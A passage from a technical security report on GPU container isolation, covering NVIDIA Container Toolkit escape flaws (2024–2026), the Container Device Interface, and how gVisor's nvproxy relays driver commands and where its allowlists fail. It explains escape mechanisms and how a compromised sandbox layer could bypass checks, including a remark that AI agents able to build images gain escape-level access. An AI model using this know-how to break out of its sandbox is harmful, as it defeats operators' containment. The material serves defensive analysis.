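Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to a difference between two types of hook. The Open Container Initiative specification, an industry standard, defines several points at which a runtime can call a hook. Legacy mode's original hook was a `prestart` hook, which according to Wiz runs in a clean environment. The new one was a `createContainer` hook, a type that runs after the runtime has prepared the container's view of the file system but before it confines the container to that view. Hooks of this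 type also inherit the image's environment variables unless their definition prevents it.

On Linux, some environment variables determine which libraries a program loads when it starts. An attacker could set one of these in an image to make the hook load a library from that image. The library's code then ran as part of the hook, with administrator privileges on the host.

This attack was much simpler than the one from 2024. The attacker's code had full privileges from the start, so it didn't need a sequence of mounts or Docker's socket. Wiz built the image with only the malicious library and three lines of instructions.

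NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 and told operators who couldn't update to turn the hook off. The fix may well be a change that the release notes list as "Added NVIDIA_CTK_DEBUG environment variable to hooks". Although this looks like a minor debugging aid, a hook that has its own list of variables need not inherit the image's.

BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA reports container escape vulnerabilities in Container Toolkit* (2025) describes two flaws covered in NVIDIA's July bulletin. The second, CVE-2025-23267, was in `update-ldcache`, a hook that refreshes the container's index of libraries. A malicious image could make this hook follow a link and tamper with data outside the container.

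### What CDI removes and what it keeps

Some operators avoided the 2024 flaw because they used the Container Device Interface (CDI). An example CDI specification from CNCF, the cloud-software foundation behind the standard, lists device files to create, host files to mount, and hooks to run. Container software that supports CDI, such as Podman, reads the specification and makes the changes itself.

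CDI bypasses the toolkit's older code for finding libraries in the image and mounting them. CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23359 were both in that code, so neither affected containers set up through CDI. In early 2025, an operator would reasonably have concluded that CDI was the safer mode.

CVE-2025-23266, which followed five months later, affects all versions up to 1.17.7, but those before 1.17.5 are vulnerable only in CDI mode (GCVE, 2025). Operators on those older versions who had switched to CDI to avoid the first flaw were therefore exposed to this one, unlike those who had stayed in legacy mode.

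The difference in hook types probably explains the reversal. CDI specifications relied on `createContainer` hooks, which inherit the image's variables. Legacy mode used a `prestart` hook until version 1.17.5 added `enable-cuda-compat`, after which both modes were vulnerable.

CDI cannot easily do without hooks, because part of the setup depends on what is in the image. According to NVIDIA's *Support for Container Device Interface*, the toolkit can still add five of them:

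- `update-ldcache` refreshes the index that programs use to find libraries.
- `create-symlinks` adds links so that programs can find NVIDIA's libraries under the names they expect.
- `enable-cuda-compat` arranges for programs to use the image's compatibility libraries.
- `disable-device-node-modification` stops NVIDIA's libraries from altering device files inside the container.
- `update-application-profile` changes driver settings for particular programs, judging by its name.

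The first three work with a file tree that the image supplies, so a mistake in any of them could cause another escape. An operator can turn off the hooks individually or all at once. The laboratory could probably do without `enable-cuda-compat`, for instance, if it kept its driver recent enough for its CUDA programs.

CDI became the toolkit's default in version 1.18.0. NVIDIA deprecated legacy mode at the same time but still supports it. By default, the toolkit now generates a specification in memory each time a container starts. Operators can read the list of mounts and hooks beforehand by having the toolkit write it to a file, using a command that NVIDIA describes alongside the hook program's source code.

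Even with a correct CDI specification, the runtime still has to place the host's files at paths inside the image's file tree, where an attacker may have planted links. runc has to solve this problem for every mount in every container, with or without a GPU, so CDI moves some of the risk from NVIDIA's code to a more widely used program.

### Other flaws up to December 2026

*Security update for nvidia-container-toolkit* moved SUSE Linux customers to version 1.18.0 and fixed nine flaws from 2024 and 2025. A tenth flaw followed in 2026.

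| Flaw | Public since | What it allowed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | Access to the host's whole file tree | 1.16.2 in part, 1.17.4 fully |
| CVE-2024-0133 | September 2024 | Tampering with the host's file system | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2024-0134 | November 2024 | Creating files on the host through links | 1.17.0 |
| CVE-2024-0135 | January 2025 | Changing a program on the host | 1.17.3 |
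| CVE-2024-0136 | January 2025 | Reading and writing host devices, in non-default setups | 1.17.3 |
| CVE-2024-0137 | January 2025 | Running code on the host's network, in non-default setups | 1.17.3 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | The same access as CVE-2024-0132, despite the first patch | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Running code inside a privileged hook | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2025-23267 | July 2025 | Tampering with data outside the container through a link | 1.17.8 |
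| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Running code and gaining privileges through a race | 1.19.1 |

CVE-2024-0135 probably came from how the toolkit refreshed the library index. It ran the host's indexing program on the container's files, which gave a malicious container a chance to alter the program. The host would later run the altered program with full privileges. From version 1.17.3, the toolkit runs a temporary copy of the program instead, so the container can't reach the original.

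CVE-2024-0136 could let untrusted code access the host's devices, but only if the operator had changed the toolkit's default configuration. It was published on 28 January 2025 (GCVE, 2025), two weeks before the incomplete fix became public.

CVE-2026-24260 appears to be the most recent toolkit flaw as of early December 2026. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published a record on 1 July, *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), that describes it in general terms as another time-of-check to time-of-use race. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives it a preliminary score of 8.5 and lists all versions up to 1.19.0 as affected.

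Neither record identifies the vulnerable part of the toolkit or specifies whether the flaw affects CDI mode. The version 1.19.1 change list in NewReleases' *NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.19.1* has no entry that clearly corresponds to the flaw either. Operators therefore can't tell whether turning off a hook would have helped, and Red Hat offers no workaround. Updating was the only sure remedy, but some operators had to wait for it. Amazon released a fixed package for its version of Linux on 20 July, nearly three weeks after the flaw became public, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026).

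The flaw occurred even though NVIDIA had already adopted a general defence against this kind of mistake. NewReleases' *NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.18.1* records that version's switch to `os.Root`, a feature of the Go programming language that keeps file operations within one directory even when a link leads elsewhere. The new race still affected 1.18.1 and later versions. Some of the toolkit's code may not use the feature, or the race may involve mounts, which `os.Root` does not cover.

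People seem to have been looking for similar flaws in the CDI hooks at the time. huntr's *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit*, a list of reports submitted to a bug-bounty site, includes one from 22 May 2026 about a time-of-check to time-of-use race in how a CDI hook resolves links. The site marks it as a duplicate, which normally means that somebody had already reported the same problem. The flaw could be CVE-2026-24260, but no public source connects the two.

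NVIDIA's release notes for version 1.18.2 mention a bug, which has no CVE number, that made every GPU available to a container whose settings specified none. On the laboratory's machine, a job that should have had no GPU could have opened the device files for all eight GPUs and sent requests to the driver. The bug would have removed a restriction that the operator thought was in place, though it would not by itself have let the job read another job's GPU memory.

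### What researchers found at cloud providers

Container escapes are most dangerous when unrelated customers share machines. While investigating CVE-2024-0132, Wiz found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers, which it did not name. In some cases, an attacker could have taken over a Kubernetes cluster used by multiple customers.

In its account of the 2025 flaw, Wiz writes that its researchers had earlier used similar escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers, and at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. Wiz does not say that those escapes went through NVIDIA's toolkit, so they are better evidence about containers in general than about the toolkit.

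These were all demonstrations by researchers. No real-world attack on the toolkit is publicly known. NHN Cloud attributed its 2026 breach to a driver flaw, not to the toolkit. For CVE-2025-23359, CISA recorded only a proof of concept. OffSeq, a threat-tracking site, had found no reports of attacks using CVE-2026-24260 as of 13 November 2026.

CISA assessed the state of exploitation of CVE-2025-23266 as "none" on 18 July 2025, one day after Wiz published a complete working example. The assessment therefore does not rule out later attacks by anyone who copied that example.

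The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none took place. An escape during setup happens before any monitoring inside the container starts, and it misuses a process that is supposed to run with high privileges. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner may never notice. Trend Micro recommends that operators watch for containers that mount the host's root directory or connect to the runtime's socket, since ordinary jobs have little reason to do either.

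### A privileged program that trusts the image

Each flaw whose details are public arose because a program with high privileges on the host acted on something the image's author controlled, such as a path, a link or an environment variable. Computer scientists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker without authority gets a privileged program to misuse its own.

Similar flaws also occur in software unrelated to GPUs. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Docker fixed two in Docker Sandboxes, its isolated environment for AI agents. A malicious guest could use symbolic links to escape the workspace it shared with the host. One flaw was in the program that served files to the guest on Macs, and the other was in a relay for Unix sockets. They scored 9.4 and 8.7 on the CVSS 4.0 severity scale. Giving a guest its own kernel therefore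 doesn't prevent such escapes if a helper on the host follows paths that the guest supplies.

Checking paths more carefully helps, but NVIDIA's two attempts at fixing the 2024 flaw show how easy it is to miss a case. Reducing what the privileged program does is more reliable. Version 1.17.4 did this by no longer mounting the image's libraries. Another approach is to limit the damage if the program goes wrong. For example, `update-ldcache` has run in isolated namespaces since version 1.17.7, but that version was still vulnerable to both of the July 2025 flaws.

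Wiz advises operators not to rely on containers as their only barrier, and to put at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, between customers. Wiz sells cloud-security products, but its advice fits the toolkit's history. Three flaws in less than a year gave malicious images a route to full control of the host.

### Is an operator who controls every image safe?

The known exploits arrive in a container image, so an operator might argue that they don't threaten a private machine at a laboratory that builds all its own images.

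This is a good but limited defence. Setup finishes before the job's program starts, so code that arrives later normally cannot interfere with it. The laboratory could start each job from a fixed image it had built itself and download the untrusted package only after the container was running. The package could still attack the driver, but it could not have influenced the toolkit. Trend Micro recommends a related measure, a check that blocks unapproved images before they reach production machines.

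However, few operators control everything that goes into their images. Most build on a public image and install packages from the internet, and any of these could be malicious. A malicious package installed while the laboratory builds an image can plant files and links in it, which is all the 2024 flaw required. The 2025 flaw would be harder to exploit this way because it relies on environment variables, which an image stores separately from its files. Wiz also warns that an attacker may gain access to a company's image registry or persuade a developer to run a malicious image.

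The toolkit can also run setup on a file tree that a job has already controlled. This happens when a container restarts with the files that the job changed, or when the laboratory saves a running container as a new image so that a researcher can continue later. An operator can avoid this by always starting from a clean copy. Environment variables need similar care because many systems let users set them when they submit a job, even when the image is fixed.

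Until more details of the 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-24260, are public, an operator can't assume that control over container images would have prevented an attack. NVIDIA mentions a crafted container image in its description of CVE-2025-23359 but not in its description of the 2026 flaw. The score that Red Hat lists for the newer flaw is based on an attacker who has an ordinary account and needs no help from anyone else. Amazon's is based on an attacker who has no account but needs someone to take an action, such as running a malicious image.

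Many services can't use this defence. A cloud company that rents out GPUs by the container has to run whatever images its customers bring. A laboratory may be in the same position if it lets AI agents set up their own environments, because an agent that can build an image and have the host run it has all the access that Wiz's exploits required.

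## How does gVisor let a sandboxed program use a GPU?

Once the Container Toolkit has set up a container, the job's program starts and sends commands to the GPU driver. In an ordinary container, these commands go directly to the host's kernel. gVisor intercepts them, checks each one against a list of supported commands, and passes the supported ones to the same driver in the host's kernel.

### What gVisor does for programs without a GPU

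gVisor gives each sandbox a kernel-like program of its own, the Sentry. The Sentry reimplements much of the Linux kernel in Go, a programming language that prevents most memory errors, and it runs as an ordinary process on the host. When a sandboxed program makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry answers it. If the program creates a namespace, for instance, the Sentry just updates its own records. Sometimes the Sentry needs something from the host, such as more memory, and makes a system call of its own to get it. But it does not simply forward the program's call.

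An attacker might still find a bug in the Sentry and take it over, so when a sandbox starts, gVisor applies a seccomp filter that limits the system calls the Sentry can make to the host. Container software usually applies such a filter to the job's program, and the filter has to allow almost any call a normal program might need. The Sentry needs fewer kinds of call, so its filter can be stricter.

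gVisor's *GPU Support*, the project's user guide as it stood in May 2024, gives CVE-2022-0185 as an example. Exploiting this Linux kernel flaw requires system calls that deal with namespaces and capabilities. A sandboxed program that makes those calls reaches the Sentry's version of the code, which doesn't have the flaw. If an attacker has already taken over the Sentry, the seccomp filter blocks the calls.

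This protection remains in place when a job uses a GPU, and machine-learning jobs especially need it. According to a gVisor (2023) blog post, most models available online at the time came in Python's Pickle format. Pickle files can run arbitrary code when loaded, so a researcher can run an attacker's code just by opening a downloaded model. With gVisor, that code can't attack most of the host's kernel directly, but it can still send commands to the GPU driver.

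### Why the Sentry can't replace the driver

The Sentry can replace Linux's handling of processes and namespaces because that work is mostly bookkeeping, but a GPU driver has to operate a physical device. To replace the driver, the Sentry would have to manage the GPU's page tables and channels, work with the GSP's closed firmware, and keep up with every change NVIDIA makes. Two sandboxes sharing a GPU also couldn't each run a full driver for it.

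gVisor's developers decided to relay the commands instead. The part of the Sentry that does this is called nvproxy. It provides NVIDIA's device files inside the sandbox and passes ioctl calls on them to the driver on the host. According to the user guide, it intervenes as little as possible and does not imitate the kernel-mode driver's logic.

This makes GPU commands an exception to the rule that the Sentry doesn't forward a program's calls. The host's driver still acts with full privileges on values that the sandboxed program chose. The guide therefore tells users to keep NVIDIA's driver up to date "with or without gVisor".

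### One command from the program to the driver

The small program that doubled a million numbers opens `/dev/nvidiactl` early on and asks the driver to create an object for its GPU address space. Each time the program opens this control file, the Sentry separately opens the real one on the host, which preserves the driver's check that a handle came from the same opening of the file.

The request to create the object then goes through these steps:

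1. The program makes an ioctl call with a command number and the address of a parameter block. gVisor intercepts the call, and the Sentry hands it to nvproxy.
2. nvproxy looks up the command in its list for the installed driver version. Because this is the allocation command, it also looks up the class of object. If either is missing, nvproxy doesn't forward the command, and gVisor's debug log records it as unknown.
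3. nvproxy copies the parameter block into the Sentry's memory. This block contains a pointer to a second block with details for the class, so nvproxy copies that too. It follows any further pointers in the same way.
4. In its copy, nvproxy replaces each pointer with the address of the corresponding copied block. Some other commands also contain file descriptors, the numbers by which a process refers to its open files, and nvproxy replaces these with the Sentry's own.
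5. The Sentry makes the ioctl call on the host's device file. The host's kernel checks the command number against the seccomp filter and then runs NVIDIA's driver code.
6. The driver writes its results into the Sentry's copy. nvproxy copies them back to the program's memory, and the program continues as if it had called the driver itself.

Step 4 has to replace addresses and file descriptors because they only have meaning within one process. The driver receives the call from the Sentry, where the program's address might point to unrelated data or to nothing.

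gVisor gives the driver a copy of the parameters, and another thread in the program can't change that copy while the driver is reading it, which rules out one kind of race condition. But the values pass through unchanged, so if the driver mishandles a particular size or index in a supported command, it will still do so under gVisor.

### Memory that the program and the GPU share

Besides passing parameters, some commands let the program and the GPU share memory. gVisor's design document explains three such cases.

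Mapping GPU memory into a program takes a newly opened device file, an ioctl call and then a call to `mmap`. In gVisor, the Sentry opens the file and makes the ioctl call, but the memory has to appear in the program's process. This works because the driver lets one process make the ioctl call and another call `mmap`.

The last step depends on gVisor's "platform", its method of running the program's code and intercepting system calls. Process-based platforms run the code in a sandboxed host process that shares the Sentry's open files, so the Sentry can have that process call `mmap` on the file it prepared. NVIDIA's driver then sets the right caching for the memory. With ordinary caching, a write to the doorbell register could stay in the processor's cache instead of reaching the GPU.

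Once the mapping exists, the program writes to the doorbell directly and nvproxy has no further part in it.

Unified memory, which the CPU and GPU can both use, is harder to handle. gVisor maps the real `/dev/nvidia-uvm` file into the program rather than giving it an ordinary buffer and copying data between that buffer and the driver's memory. A page fault on the GPU can require a copy, and the Sentry can't intercept those faults, so it wouldn't know when to copy.

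NVIDIA's module requires the address of each unified-memory mapping to match its position in the mapped file. If the program asks to read a file into a unified-memory buffer, for example, the Sentry needs that buffer mapped at the same address in its own process to put the data there, but it may already be using the address for something else. On process-based platforms, the program can still use its unified memory when this happens, but system calls like this one may fail. The design document suggests copying the data with two of the module's own commands if programs turn out to need it.

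The third case is the program's own memory, pinned for the GPU to use. The driver looks up the address it receives in the process that made the call, which is now the Sentry. nvproxy therefore has to recreate the program's memory there:

1. It reserves an empty range of addresses in the Sentry, as large as the program's memory.
2. It finds the pages that hold the program's memory and marks them as in use so that the Sentry won't release them.
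3. It maps those pages into the reserved range in the right order, because the driver needs one continuous block.
4. It sends the command with the new address, and the driver has the host's kernel pin the pages.
5. It removes the temporary range but keeps the pages marked as in use until the program frees the driver's object.

The last step requires nvproxy to track at least some driver objects. A July 2024 version of gVisor's *nvproxy.go* (2023) has records for clients and their objects. The design document also raised the possibility of tracking every object and rejecting any command with an invalid handle. That would add a second check in case the driver's own check failed.

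### A table for every driver version

To copy a parameter block correctly, nvproxy needs its exact layout, including which bytes hold pointers or file descriptors. NVIDIA can change these layouts in any release. An ordinary container avoids the problem because its user-mode driver comes from the same release as the host's kernel modules. But one version of gVisor may have to work with many driver releases, so nvproxy has separate tables for different releases.

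Using the wrong table could let a malicious program choose which part of the Sentry's memory the driver reads or overwrites. For example, if a new release moved a pointer eight bytes further along and nvproxy still used the old layout, it would translate the wrong bytes and leave the real pointer as the program wrote it. The driver would then use that address in the Sentry's memory.

The July 2024 code guards against such mismatches by looking up the host's driver version when it sets up the GPU devices. If the version has no entry, the code stops with an error instead of falling back to the nearest version.

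gVisor's *package nvproxy*, the documentation for the code as of July 2025, shows what an entry covers. For each driver version, nvproxy has lists of supported commands for the main module and the shared-memory module, second-layer commands, and object classes. It also links its own parameter layouts to their names in NVIDIA's source and stores a checksum for NVIDIA's installer. These probably help the developers compare layouts when a new release comes out.

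NVIDIA releases new driver versions frequently. In the 580 series of its data-centre driver, the release notes went from edition 4, for version 580.105.08 in November 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025), to edition 8, for version 580.159.03 in April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA later released 580.167.08, and it maintains other series at the same time.

This can make it hard to patch quickly. Suppose the laboratory runs gVisor on its own machines and wants to install NVIDIA's fixes of 30 September 2026 the day they come out. If its copy of gVisor has no entry for the new driver, GPU jobs won't start in the sandbox after the update. The laboratory could keep the old driver until gVisor supports the new one, but untrusted jobs could then attack flaws that NVIDIA has just made public. Or it could run the jobs in ordinary containers, but it would then lose gVisor's protection for the rest of the kernel.

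As a third choice, the laboratory could add the entry itself, since gVisor is open source. This may be easy if NVIDIA changed none of the relevant layouts, but somebody has to check. The safest course is probably to install the new driver and pause untrusted GPU jobs until gVisor supports it. Before updating, the laboratory can run `runsc nvproxy list-supported-drivers` to see which driver versions its installed copy of gVisor accepts.

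Google Cloud customers have less to do. According to the 2024 user guide, gVisor supports the drivers offered by Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's container service, and drops them when GKE does. Google Cloud ensures that the default and latest drivers for each GKE version work with its sandbox. Everyone else depends on Google's choice of drivers, and gVisor may never support a release that Google skips.

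### No extra isolation between GPU jobs

According to its design document, gVisor does not aim to isolate GPU jobs from one another beyond what the driver and hardware already do. It is meant to protect the host from a job. If the laboratory's unreviewed code shares a GPU with the job that serves the valuable model, gVisor adds nothing to the protection that the GPU's page tables give the weights. Google Cloud therefore warns customers not to run sandboxed jobs with GPU time-sharing, in which several containers take turns on one GPU.

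The same limit applies to direct memory access (DMA). The user guide says that gVisor does not validate DMA buffers and adds no hardware isolation to what NVIDIA's driver sets up. If an operator turns off the IOMMU to speed up communication between GPUs, gVisor does not replace the lost protection.

### What works as of late 2026

gVisor's GPU support has grown a lot since 2023, when its developers had tested only some PyTorch programs on four models of GPU. The table gives the most recent status available for each feature, though some entries are much older than others.

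| Feature | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs on Google Cloud | T4, L4, A100 and H100 fully supported; H200, B200, GB200 and RTX PRO 6000 in preview | October 2026 |
| Drivers on Google Cloud | Latest and default versions for each GKE version | October 2026 |
| Kinds of job on Google Cloud | CUDA only | October 2026 |
| Direct links between machines | No RDMA or IMEX on Google Cloud, with exceptions possible on request | October 2026 |
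| Device files | Control file, numbered GPU files and shared-memory file | May 2024 |
| MIG | Necessary device files unsupported | May 2024 |
| CDI | Proposed change still a draft | March 2026 |
| KVM platform | Doesn't work with CUDA | February 2025 |

Google Cloud will not add the older V100 and P100 GPUs, because they need the closed version of NVIDIA's kernel modules. RDMA lets a network card transfer data directly to and from another machine's memory, and IMEX is NVIDIA's service for sharing GPU memory between machines. A training job on one machine can run without either, but a large job spread over many machines would probably perform worse without them.

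The set of supported commands has also grown. In 2024, nvproxy did not support graphics or video. By July 2025, its seccomp filter depended on which driver capabilities were enabled for the container, so a compute job could have a narrower filter than a graphics job. A later proposal, *Adds device, ioctls, and new CapProfiling capability* (luiscape, 2026), would let sandboxed programs use GPU profiling tools. Each addition makes gVisor more useful but lets sandboxed programs reach more of the driver's code.

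gVisor's GPU setup was built around the Container Toolkit's legacy mode. According to a7i's *feat(nvproxy): support nvidia-container-runtime csv mode*, gVisor prepared the host for a GPU job only if it found NVIDIA's legacy hook in the container's definition. Containers set up through the Container Device Interface (CDI) don't have that hook, so gVisor skipped the preparation. a7i's change would fix this, but it was still a draft in March 2026.

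Because the toolkit now uses CDI by default, an operator without the fix may have to switch the toolkit back to its deprecated legacy mode. CDI support is becoming more important because one of NVIDIA's newer ways of managing GPUs on Kubernetes, released in August 2026, requires it. Google's service uses its own software to add GPUs to containers and does not depend on NVIDIA's hook. All of these methods do the setup outside the Sentry, which is why CVE-2024-0132 affected gVisor.

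Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into partitions with their own compute units and memory. NVIDIA's *Device Nodes and Capabilities* explains that a container accesses a partition through device files under `/dev/nvidia-caps`. gVisor did not support those files in May 2024, so a sandboxed job could not use a partition in the normal way. Google Cloud's October 2026 list of limitations does not mention MIG, so it may now work there, but operators should test it before relying on it.

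**The KVM platform.** Besides its process-based platforms, gVisor has one that uses KVM, the Linux kernel's virtualisation feature. This platform runs the program's code in a virtual machine, with the Sentry in place of a guest kernel. In *Allow nvproxy to be enabled on platform/kvm*, gVisor developer nixprime (2025) describes two obstacles to using this platform with nvproxy.

One problem is that the Sentry manages the program's page tables on this platform and marks all memory for ordinary caching, which is wrong for device memory. KVM mostly corrects this on Intel processors but not on AMD ones.

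The other is unified memory. Before the Sentry can give this memory to the program, it must map the memory in its own process at the same address the program will use, and that address may already be in use. CUDA programs map 2 MB of the shared-memory file when they start, even if they never use unified memory, so they all fail on the existing code. nixprime got a small test program to run with a modified version of that code. But programs that do use unified memory would still fail unpredictably, because Linux randomises where processes place their data. gVisor could steer programs away from the Sentry's addresses, but this would reveal the Sentry's memory layout to an attacker.

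Even with these problems solved, nvproxy would still send the program's commands to NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel. The KVM platform therefore differs from passthrough, where the driver runs inside the virtual machine.

### How much speed does a job lose?

gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, the project's home page as of November 2026, promises "near-native performance" on GPUs. The 2024 user guide called the overhead negligible. Neither claim comes with a measurement.

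The claims are plausible for jobs that spend most of their time on the GPU. nvproxy adds work to each ioctl call, but a program makes most of those calls while it sets up its objects and memory. After that, it submits work through the doorbell, which takes no longer inside the sandbox than outside. GPU functions run on the same hardware at the same speed.

A job may lose more time on its other system calls. In an August 2026 version of its guide, Google Cloud warns that programs with many small file operations may need more resources in gVisor. gVisor's developers argue that machine-learning programs typically don't do much input and output. That fits a model that stays in GPU memory and answers queries, but a training job that reads millions of small image files could be an exception. The laboratory would have to run its own job with and without gVisor to find out whether gVisor slows it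 down.

A job that has to load a large model can take a long time to start. gVisor's *Checkpoint/Restore* describes how gVisor can save a running GPU job and restore it later, perhaps on another machine. gVisor first runs a tool called `cuda-checkpoint` on every CUDA process in the sandbox, then saves the rest of the container. This lets a service load a model once and start new copies of the job from the saved state. The feature doesn't work on Arm processors, so it can't be used on machines built around the GB200.

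### Who uses it

Google Cloud is the clearest example of nvproxy in production. It has offered GPUs in its gVisor sandbox since GKE version 1.29.2 and charges nothing extra for the sandbox, but it doesn't publish how many customers use GPUs this way. Northflank, a company that hosts other companies' software, also uses gVisor for GPU jobs. It prefers small virtual machines and uses gVisor where its cloud provider doesn't allow virtual machines to run inside one another, according to its *GPU sandboxes*.

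The best public data on gVisor at scale come from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, but they cover only CPU jobs. Tencent's engineers reported on gVisor's blog in April 2026 that they ran millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents. They compared gVisor with ordinary containers on 74,379 coding tasks. Before they fixed any problems, 85.18% of the tasks passed in gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. After the fixes, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%.

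These results suggest that the Sentry can replace the Linux kernel for most software, after some debugging. They don't cover nvproxy, although Tencent's engineers listed easier GPU use among their reasons for choosing gVisor. A GPU job may also fail for reasons that don't affect CPU jobs, such as a command missing from nvproxy's tables.

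## What does an allowlist of devices and commands stop, and what gets through?

nvproxy uses its tables as an allowlist, refusing any command they don't contain. This may stop an attack, but it may also make a legitimate job fail. An operator can apply allowlists to a GPU job at three levels: the device files it may open, the ioctl numbers it may send, and the commands and object classes inside an ioctl call's parameters.

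### What each allowlist can see

Control groups, which cap a container's memory and processor time, can also limit which devices it uses. The Linux kernel documentation's *Device Whitelist Controller* describes a version in which each entry on the list gives a device's type, its major and minor numbers (which identify the driver and the particular device), and the permitted kinds of access. The kernel checks the list when a process opens or tries to create a device file. The check on creation stops a job with administrator rights inside its container from making its own file for a GPU it wasn't given.

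On the laboratory's machine, the scheduler can use this list to give the unreviewed job `/dev/nvidia3` and withhold the files for the other seven GPUs. But every CUDA job also needs the control file and the shared-memory file, which serve the whole machine. The device list doesn't restrict what the job sends through these two files once it has opened them.

An operator can still withhold device files that compute jobs don't need. As of May 2024, gVisor did not expose `/dev/nvidia-drm` or `/dev/nvidia-modeset`, which belong to the driver's graphics side, so a sandboxed job could not attack the driver through them.

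A seccomp filter can check an ioctl command's number against a list. *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024) lists the filter's inputs as the system call number, the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and six argument values. For an ioctl call, the arguments include the command number and usually the address of the parameter block. The filter can't follow that address to read the parameters.

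Linux doesn't let seccomp filters read parameters from memory because another thread could change them after the check. The same kind of flaw let containers escape through the Container Toolkit. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that the limit rules out such attacks, but also warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox".

This kind of filter is poorly suited to NVIDIA's driver because the driver puts many functions behind a few command numbers. Besides the allocation and control commands, gVisor's developers point to a memory-management command whose parameter selects one of several functions. The filter has to permit all the functions behind a command number or none of them.

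nvproxy can tell one inner command or class from another because it works from its own copy of the parameters, which the job can't change.

| Allowlist | Where the check happens | What it can tell apart | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device files | Host's kernel, when a process opens or creates the file | One device from another | Every command sent after that |
| Ioctl numbers | Host's kernel, at each ioctl call | One ioctl number from another | Parameters in memory |
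| Inner commands and classes | nvproxy, inside the Sentry | One second-layer command or class from another | Dangerous values in a permitted command |

nvproxy's check runs inside the Sentry, so an attacker who took over the Sentry could skip it. The host's kernel would still enforce the device list and the seccomp filter, but the filter would let the attacker send any second-layer command under the permitted control number. Perot calls the filter gVisor's second layer of defence and names GPU proxying among the features that require a looser filter.

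Speed is a weak reason to keep the filter loose. When Perot replaced gVisor's filter with one that approved everything, a large software build took at most 3.6% less time.

### Four imagined bugs

Suppose the author of the laboratory's unreviewed job is malicious and knows of four unpatched bugs, each of which would give control of the host's kernel:

- **The namespace bug** is in the Linux kernel, outside the GPU driver.
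- **The unused-command bug** is in a driver command that has its own ioctl number and that CUDA never uses.
- **The channel bug** is in the code that creates a channel for submitting work, which every CUDA job needs.
- **The profiling bug** is in a second-layer command that nvproxy doesn't support. The attacker also knows of a bug in the Sentry.

In a plain container, the job makes its system calls directly to the host's kernel. The namespace bug works unless the container's seccomp filter blocks the necessary calls. The other three bugs are in the driver, and the job has already opened the control file. An ordinary container's filter doesn't normally distinguish between GPU commands, so the job can send any of them. It can send the profiling command without the Sentry bug, because a plain container has no Sentry.

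In gVisor, the calls that would trigger the namespace bug go to the Sentry, whose own version of the code doesn't contain the bug. nvproxy blocks the unused command. Even if the attacker had taken over the Sentry, the seccomp filter would still block the command, because the command has its own number.

The channel bug can be triggered from inside gVisor. The class is on nvproxy's allowlist, so nvproxy copies the parameters and sends them to the host's driver, which mishandles them as it would in a plain container.

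Exploiting the profiling bug takes two steps. nvproxy blocks the profiling command, so the attacker must first use the Sentry bug to take control of the Sentry. The attacker can then send the command directly to the host's driver. The seccomp filter doesn't stop it because the filter checks only the control number, which is permitted.

| Bug | Plain container | gVisor |
|---|---|---|
| Namespace | Usually reaches the host | Blocked |
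| Unused command | Reaches the host | Blocked, even from a compromised Sentry |
| Channel | Reaches the host | Reaches the host |
| Profiling | Reaches the host | Reaches the host only with the Sentry bug |

An attacker with a choice would use the channel bug, so gVisor's protection depends heavily on how many serious bugs lie in commands that CUDA needs. Some of those commands are among the most likely to contain bugs. The minimal CUDA job that gVisor's developers recorded used commands that allocate, duplicate and free objects in the driver's object tree, where use-after-free mistakes are easy to make. An attacker might trigger one by sending permitted commands in an order that no normal program uses, and an allowlist that checks each command separately would not block that sequence.

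gVisor could check more than the command. Its developers considered restricting the values of parameters as well, but saw two costs. It would slow down development, and restrictions added after launch could break programs that people already ran.

### What gVisor and Google promise

gVisor's developers are open about the channel type of bug. They write in the user guide that gVisor is "much less effective" against flaws in NVIDIA's driver, because it passes supported calls through to the kernel module.

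According to the guide, the seccomp filter blocks calls to features that gVisor doesn't support. This is true for features with their own ioctl numbers, but only nvproxy's check blocks unsupported second-layer commands.

Google Cloud gives GKE Sandbox customers a milder version of the same warning, saying that gVisor doesn't mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities but still protects against Linux kernel vulnerabilities. This protection is worth having, since a plain container would leave the laboratory exposed to both kinds of vulnerability. But neither Google nor gVisor's developers promise that a sandboxed GPU job can't take over the host through the driver.

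### What limits direct memory access

None of the allowlists covers work that a job submits through the doorbell, including commands that make the GPU copy data to or from main memory. gVisor doesn't validate these transfers either. In a discussion on gVisor's mailing list about machines without an IOMMU (Liu and Ge, 2023), Liu pointed to no protection beyond what NVIDIA's driver sets up.

The main limit is therefore the GPU's page tables. If the job writes a copy command with an address meant to reach the host kernel's memory, the GPU reports a fault unless the driver has wrongly created a page-table entry for that address.

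nvproxy has a small part in this. Because it gives the driver its own mapping of the pages that a job wants pinned, the job can't have the Sentry's private memory pinned just by naming an address there. But once the driver has pinned the pages, gVisor has no control over what the GPU does with them.

The IOMMU, if the operator has left it on, adds a second limit that doesn't depend on the GPU's page tables. But it normally treats the GPU as one device, so if two jobs share a GPU, the IOMMU lets the GPU reach both jobs' pinned memory, and only the page tables stop each job from reaching the other's.

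An allowlist can help indirectly by blocking a faulty command that would make the driver create a bad entry. Once that entry exists, the allowlist can't detect a bad transfer.

### Google's own chips have a different route to the kernel

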